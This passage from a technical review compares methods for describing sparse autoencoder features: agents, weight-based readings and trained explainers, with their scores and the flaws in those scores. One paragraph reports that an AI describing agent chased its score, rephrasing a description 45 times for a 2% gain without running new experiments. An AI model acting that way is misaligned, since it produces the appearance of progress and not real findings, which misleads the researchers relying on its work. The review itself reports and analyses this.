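- Contrastive pairs are matched texts that differ only in the supposed trigger.
- Break tests are unusual cases that the agent writes in order to refute its current description.

The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, at least 1,900 times as much as the descriptions that Paulo and colleagues produced at $200 per million.

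On 27 features, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared it with Delphi, which writes a description in one pass, and with human interpretability experts. The experts used Neuronpedia to test their own texts and see how strengthening a feature changed the model's output.

| Describer | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
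| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

(The embedding score compares numerical representations of the description and the texts. The summary of the results gives the experts 58%, but that is their detection score alone.)

#### Does testing add little?

These figures could mean that testing is not worth the effort. The agent did no better than Delphi, and the experts, who could test whatever they liked, did much worse. Many SAE features may have no short, accurate description for testing to find. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider this possible, and some evidence supports it. The best description of each feature scored 91.6% on average for the five features with at least half of their activation on a single token, and 76.7% for the five whose activation was most spread out over different tokens.

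But the agent's results are not a clean measure of how much testing helps. The agent forgot early findings in long runs and sometimes replaced a correct description with a worse one. It also put effort into raising its score without learning more about the feature. In one case it tested four theories in five rounds, then rephrased its description 45 times for a gain of 2%, without running another experiment. As Parkhamchuk and Payne adjusted its instructions, its descriptions became more like Delphi's, because that style scored higher. A simple script that tried several ways of writing a description and kept the highest-scoring one outscored both the agent and Delphi.

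#### Or do the scores punish careful descriptions?

Another possibility is that the experts' descriptions were better but the scorer couldn't use them. The experts wrote them to cover unusual cases, weak activations and effects on output. Parkhamchuk and Payne think all these qualifications confused the language model that did the scoring.

The clearest evidence that the scorer misapplied some descriptions comes from a feature that activates on "so far", "thus far" and "to date". Delphi's description, which mentioned only "so far", scored 97.5% on detection, while the experts' description, which included all three phrases, scored 59%. Since Delphi's description missed so little, the other two phrases must have been rare in the test. Adding them could hardly have lowered the score by 38 points if the scorer had applied the description correctly. Another of the experts' descriptions, about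 grammatical words in nonstandard uses, held up when people tested it by hand but scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. Both scores are below chance, which suggests that the scorer misapplied this description too.

Difficult features don't explain the experts' low scores either. On the five features concentrated on a single token, which should be easy to describe, the experts averaged 70.0%, about 22 points below the best description. The gap was smaller, at 17 points, on the five most spread-out features.

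SAGE's results also fit this explanation. Its descriptions improved most on generated text, which can reveal that a description is too broad. Detection with random negatives rarely reveals this, so an explainer could narrow an overly broad description without improving the scores that Parkhamchuk and Payne used. The evidence suggests that flaws in the scores account for much of the experts' deficit. It doesn't show that the agent's descriptions were better than Delphi's, because the two wrote in similar styles and their scores were highly correlated (0.81).

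#### Evidence that would decide

For each feature, researchers could compare the experts' description with Delphi's directly by collecting texts on which the two disagree, running the network on them, and counting how often each description is right. People would have to apply the descriptions, except where the wording is literal enough for a program to do it. For the "so far" feature, a search for three phrases would be enough. If the experts' descriptions were right clearly more often, the original scores would be at fault. If they did no better than Delphi's, even with people applying them, the experts' testing would have added little.

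The comparison should include both constructed texts and texts from the corpus in their natural proportions. The experts might do better on constructed texts, but the disagreements might be very rare in the corpus. In that case, testing would improve the description of the feature's boundary but hardly change predictions on ordinary text.

A fair trial of the agent would also hide the scores from it until it had finished. Researchers could run it twice on the same features, once with its four tests and once with only the excerpts, and compare the two sets of descriptions on new distinguishing inputs.

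## Describing a feature from its weights and its effects on output

Every negative example so far came from running the network on an input and finding the feature inactive. Researchers with access to the network can also examine the feature's weights and observe how the network's output changes when they strengthen the feature. If this evidence could rule out "animal" as a description of the pets feature, they would not need to find a negative example such as a wolf.

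An SAE feature has two directions. In the simplest SAEs, its activation on an internal state x is

max(0, x · e + b),

where e is the encoder direction and b is a constant. The decoder direction, d, determines the feature's effect, because an active feature adds a multiple of d to the state that later layers read. The constant b sets how far the activity extends. Suppose x · e is 5 for pets and 3 for wild animals. With b = −4 the feature activates only on pets, and with b = −2 it activates on both. The two features could have exactly the same d, so evidence about d can't contradict "animal". It can only make "pet" more plausible, for instance if the feature promotes "leash" and "vet".

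### The tokens a feature promotes

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) introduced two ways to describe a feature by its effects on output. A language model's last step gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a higher logit makes that token more likely to come next. Vocabulary projection applies this step to the feature's decoder direction and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest logits. Token change amplifies the feature on 32 random excerpts and lists the tokens whose logits change most. GPT-4o mini then writes a description from either list. For Gemma-2-2B, both methods need over 100 times less computation than collecting activating excerpts.

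The descriptions were tested in two ways. For the input test, a language model writes five texts that fit the description and five that don't, and the description passes if the first five activate the feature more strongly on average than the other five. For the output test, a judge reads three sets of text, one generated while amplifying the feature and two while amplifying random features, and has to pick the set that matches the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. The table gives pass rates in percent for two of the SAE collections.

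| Evidence shown to the explainer | Llama-3.1-8B, input | Llama-3.1-8B, output | GPT-2, input | GPT-2, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating excerpts | 56.4 | 49.6 | 44.4 | 44.1 |
| Vocabulary projection | 20.2 | 48.2 | 23.7 | 42.8 |
| Token change | 25.4 | 53.1 | 25.4 | 43.4 |
| All three | 62.7 | 51.6 | 60.4 | 47.2 |

Promoted tokens alone are a poor guide to what activates these features. Adding them to the excerpts raised the input score by 6 and 16 points but affected the output score less. For Gemma-2, combining the evidence scored 6 to 10 points higher on both tests than the best single method.

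The input score can improve without the descriptions becoming more precise. The language model is prompted to write inactive texts unrelated to the description, so a description usually passes if just one of the other five texts activates the feature. If each of those five has only a 20% chance of activating it, the description still passes about 67% of the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also suggest that longer descriptions may do well because they give the language model more chances to include an activating token.

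Promoted tokens can broaden a feature's description. In a manual comparison of 100 Gemma-2 features, descriptions based on excerpts and on promoted tokens were similar for 41%. For another 23%, the promoted tokens expressed a more general concept than the excerpts did. For another 23%, the two complemented each other. For example, one feature activates on business competition and promotes words about war, which together suggest "trade war" and "bidding war". The remaining 13% had no clear relation.

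The promoted tokens were more useful for suggesting inputs to test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features that had never activated in Neuronpedia's corpus and built prompts from the features' output descriptions and promoted tokens. The prompts activated 62% of these features in SAEs trained on the model's main internal state, but only 9% in SAEs trained on its MLP layers. The successful prompts were positive examples that the corpus lacked, but confirming them required running the network.

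### An agent that revises both descriptions

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DAFI, an agent that forms three hypotheses about a feature: what activates it, which tokens it promotes, and how the two are connected. DAFI tests each hypothesis and revises the ones that fail, for up to ten rounds.

The first version of its output score ran into the problem of positive examples again. It measured how many of the ten most promoted tokens a description covered, so a very broad description could cover them all. Liu and colleagues added tokens that the feature suppresses:

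score = (promotion covered − suppression covered) / total promotion.

Suppose amplifying a feature raises the logits of "cute" by 3 and "lovely" by 2, and lowers the logit of "fierce" by 1. The description "affectionate words" covers the first two words and scores 5/5 = 1, while "adjectives for animals" covers all three and scores (5 − 1)/5 = 0.8. Amplifying the feature once changes the logits of the whole vocabulary, so negative evidence about output is easy to collect. But this evidence doesn't show whether a text about a wolf activates the feature.

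To test the input description, DAFI writes texts that fit it and boundary texts that are similar but fall just outside it. The input score combines the share of fitting texts that activate the feature with the share of boundary texts that don't, so it can expose descriptions that are too broad or too narrow. For the pets feature, "animal" would score lower on the first measure when a text about a wolf fails to activate the feature, and "dog" would score lower on the second when a text about a cat activates it. But DAFI's repair rules treat boundary texts that activate the feature as a sign that the description covers too much, and recommend adding exclusions. Such texts are evidence that the description covers too little, so adding exclusions would be the wrong repair for "dog".

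On 100 Gemma-2-2B features, DAFI had an input score of 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE, the earlier agent that tests its own descriptions. The difference was larger on boundary texts (91.2% against 72.8%) than on fitting texts (91.6% against 84.6%). Some of DAFI's lead comes from having revised its descriptions using the input score, which SAGE had not done. DAFI's output score was 66.7%, against 27.8% for token change.

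Liu and colleagues then compared the input and output descriptions of 215 features for which both had passed. Only 29.3% of the features had the same concept in both descriptions. Another 63.7% linked different concepts. For example, one feature activates on tourism and promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai". The remaining 7% had no apparent link, including one that activates on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". These percentages are rough, because two researchers who independently classified 40 features agreed on only 70% of them. Even so, an explainer that inferred the activating inputs from the promoted tokens would often be wrong.

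DAFI can also replace the corpus with a scan of the vocabulary. It puts each of 255,994 tokens after the marker that opens a text and records the feature's activation, so every token that doesn't activate the feature is a negative example. For one feature, Neuronpedia's 45 excerpts mostly showed activity on "the", but the scan found activity on Italian words such as "nella" and "nei", which mean "in the". A token that doesn't activate a feature in the scan may still activate it in context. Another feature didn't activate on any token in the scan, but it activated on 39 of them, including "flawless", when they came after "Despite".

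### Reading the encoder

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use the encoder as well as the decoder, without any activation data. They score every token in the vocabulary by multiplying the encoder direction by the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token before the first layer. A high score means that the token tends to activate the feature, so a researcher could compare the scores for "wolf" and "cat".

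These scores are the closest thing to negative examples that we can get from weights, but they leave out the constant b. They may rank "wolf" below "cat" without showing whether "wolf" scores low enough for the feature to be off. They also describe tokens without context, so they are useful mostly in early layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, many early features had a coherent cluster of top tokens on the encoder side, but almost none did after the first third of the network. On the decoder side, the share of features with a coherent cluster rose from near zero to over 50% in the last layer.

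In the two Gemma-2 models, 24% and 26% of features had coherent clusters on the decoder side, such as "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "coldest". These shares depend on cutoffs that Liu and Deng set at the medians of one layer, so they don't measure how many features have a meaning. To check the predicted effects, they switched off features with coherent clusters and measured how much the logit of each feature's top token changed. In 88% to 100% of pairs, it changed more than when they switched off a comparable feature without a coherent cluster. This confirms the decoder's predictions but, as they point out, it doesn't test the encoder scores.

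Liu and Deng also identified features that affect attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a text. In each set of tests, switching off a feature that focuses attention on a few targets changed the next layer's attention by a median of at least 43 times as much as switching off a matched feature. A list of tokens may miss what such a feature does, even if it correctly describes when the feature activates.

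### Explainers that read a direction

An explainer can also learn to describe a feature directly from its weights. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds a feature's decoder direction to a language model's internal state while the model processes a fixed prompt ending in "The target concept is:", and trains the model to complete the sentence with a description. After training, the model can describe a new feature from its decoder direction alone.

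The training labels came from Neuronpedia, where an explainer had written them from strongly activating excerpts. Meng and colleagues inspected 200 features by hand and found no coherent pattern in the top excerpts for 155 of them. The label was accurate for only 23 of the other 45. They therefore had a language model keep only labels that seemed specific and fitted at least seven eighths of the excerpts shown. All these excerpts activate the feature, so a label that is too broad could still pass the filter.

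Training on thousands of labels may average out mistakes that vary randomly between features, but the new explainer would still learn a general tendency to choose broad categories. The explainer also never receives b, so it would have to give the same description to two features that share a direction but have different boundaries.

Some of SAEVerbalizer's descriptions were more precise than the labels. One feature always activated most strongly on "forever". Neuronpedia described it as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", and SAEVerbalizer as "forever". But Meng and colleagues selected these examples, and their main measure can't show how common such improvements are. It counts how often a new description agrees with the filtered label, and a narrower or broader description counts as agreeing, so "dog" and "animal" would both agree with "pet". The best version scored between 52% and 81%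 on three test sets. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the explainer may inherit errors from its labels.

### Training on activations

*SAEExplainer* (2026) also starts from a decoder direction and Neuronpedia's labels, but then uses activations to correct the explainer:

1. The explainer writes six candidate descriptions for each of several thousand new features.
2. Another language model writes four short texts for each candidate.
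3. The network processes the texts, and the candidate's score is the highest activation at any token in any of the four.
4. The procedure keeps a feature only if its best candidate activates it strongly enough and scores at least 10% above its worst.
5. It pairs the best candidate with the strongest one that scored at least 15% lower, or with the weakest if there is none.
6. Training makes the explainer more likely to produce the better description of each pair than the worse one, a method called direct preference optimisation.
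7. The improved explainer writes new candidates for a second round.

This corrected some labels that were much too broad, such as Neuronpedia's web development label for the feature that responds to the Dart programming language. SAEExplainer's description named Dart, its core library and several related terms. A text written from that description activated the feature at 135.5, above the previous recorded maximum of 80.6. But the text contained most of these terms, so it doesn't show which are needed to activate the feature.

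The main comparison used 300 unseen features from each of six layers, two in each of three models. The table shows the averages across the six layers, in percent. Generative accuracy is the measure used in SAGE, and the input and output scores follow Gur-Arieh and colleagues.

| Source of description | Generative accuracy | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, default | 27.4 | 57.3 | 59.2 |
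| Neuronpedia, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0 | 68.2 | 62.2 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-5 | 40.5 | 70.6 | 62.5 |
| SAEExplainer | 48.6 | 73.5 | 67.1 |

SAEExplainer clearly improved on the default labels it had learned from. Its lead over the labels from Claude and GPT-5 was smaller, and it fell behind them on the input score in one layer and on the output score in another layer.

### What the highest activation overlooks

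SAEExplainer learns from negative evidence, because the texts written for each candidate are tests on chosen inputs. But this evidence concerns the features used in training. When SAEExplainer describes a new feature, it receives only the direction and runs no tests. Training has changed which descriptions it tends to produce, but has not ruled out any description of the new feature.

The score also misses milder cases of both kinds of error. Like other scores based on generated texts, it doesn't distinguish "dog" from "pet" for the pets feature. "Animal" could score just as high, because only the best of the four texts counts. If half the texts written for "animal" are about pets, at least one of the four will be about a pet 94% of the time. The score reliably penalises only descriptions that almost never produce an activating text, like the label about web development.

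Graded activations push the explainer towards narrow descriptions. For the feature that activates at 8 on dogs indoors and 2 on dogs elsewhere, "dogs indoors" always scores 8. If a third of the texts written for "dog" are set indoors, "dog" scores 8 about 80% of the time and 2 otherwise, so it sometimes loses to "dogs indoors" but never beats it. SAEExplainer reports results that fit this account. Raising the number of candidates from two to ten increased generative accuracy but lowered the output score, which the paper attributes to a preference for high activations that "inherently narrows the semantic scope".

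Most of the paper's other measures wouldn't expose "dog" as too narrow for the pets feature:

| Measure | Would it expose "dog"? |
|---|---|
| Generative accuracy | No, because texts about dogs activate the feature. |
| Input score, and the gap between high and low activations | No, because the inactive texts are unrelated to the description and so unlikely to mention cats. |
| Output score | Only if the amplified text has so little about dogs that the judge picks another set. |
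| Similarity between descriptions of dissimilar features | No, because narrower descriptions tend to overlap less. |
| Human test with real excerpts | Yes, if the activating excerpt is about a cat. |

In the human test, three people each judged 50 features. For each feature, they read a description and chose which of two similar texts strongly activated the feature. They chose correctly for an average of 43.7 features with SAEExplainer's descriptions, 40.7 with Claude's, 37.3 with GPT's and 31.0 with Neuronpedia's default labels. Guessing would give 25. This is the best evidence that SAEExplainer's descriptions are more accurate than the default labels, because the test can expose descriptions that are too narrow as well as too broad. The lead over Claude's descriptions is only three features in 50, which could be chance.

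But the activating texts came from the top of the activation range, so the description "dogs indoors" would also pass this test for the feature that responds weakly to dogs elsewhere. The test could catch that error only if it included excerpts that activate the feature weakly.
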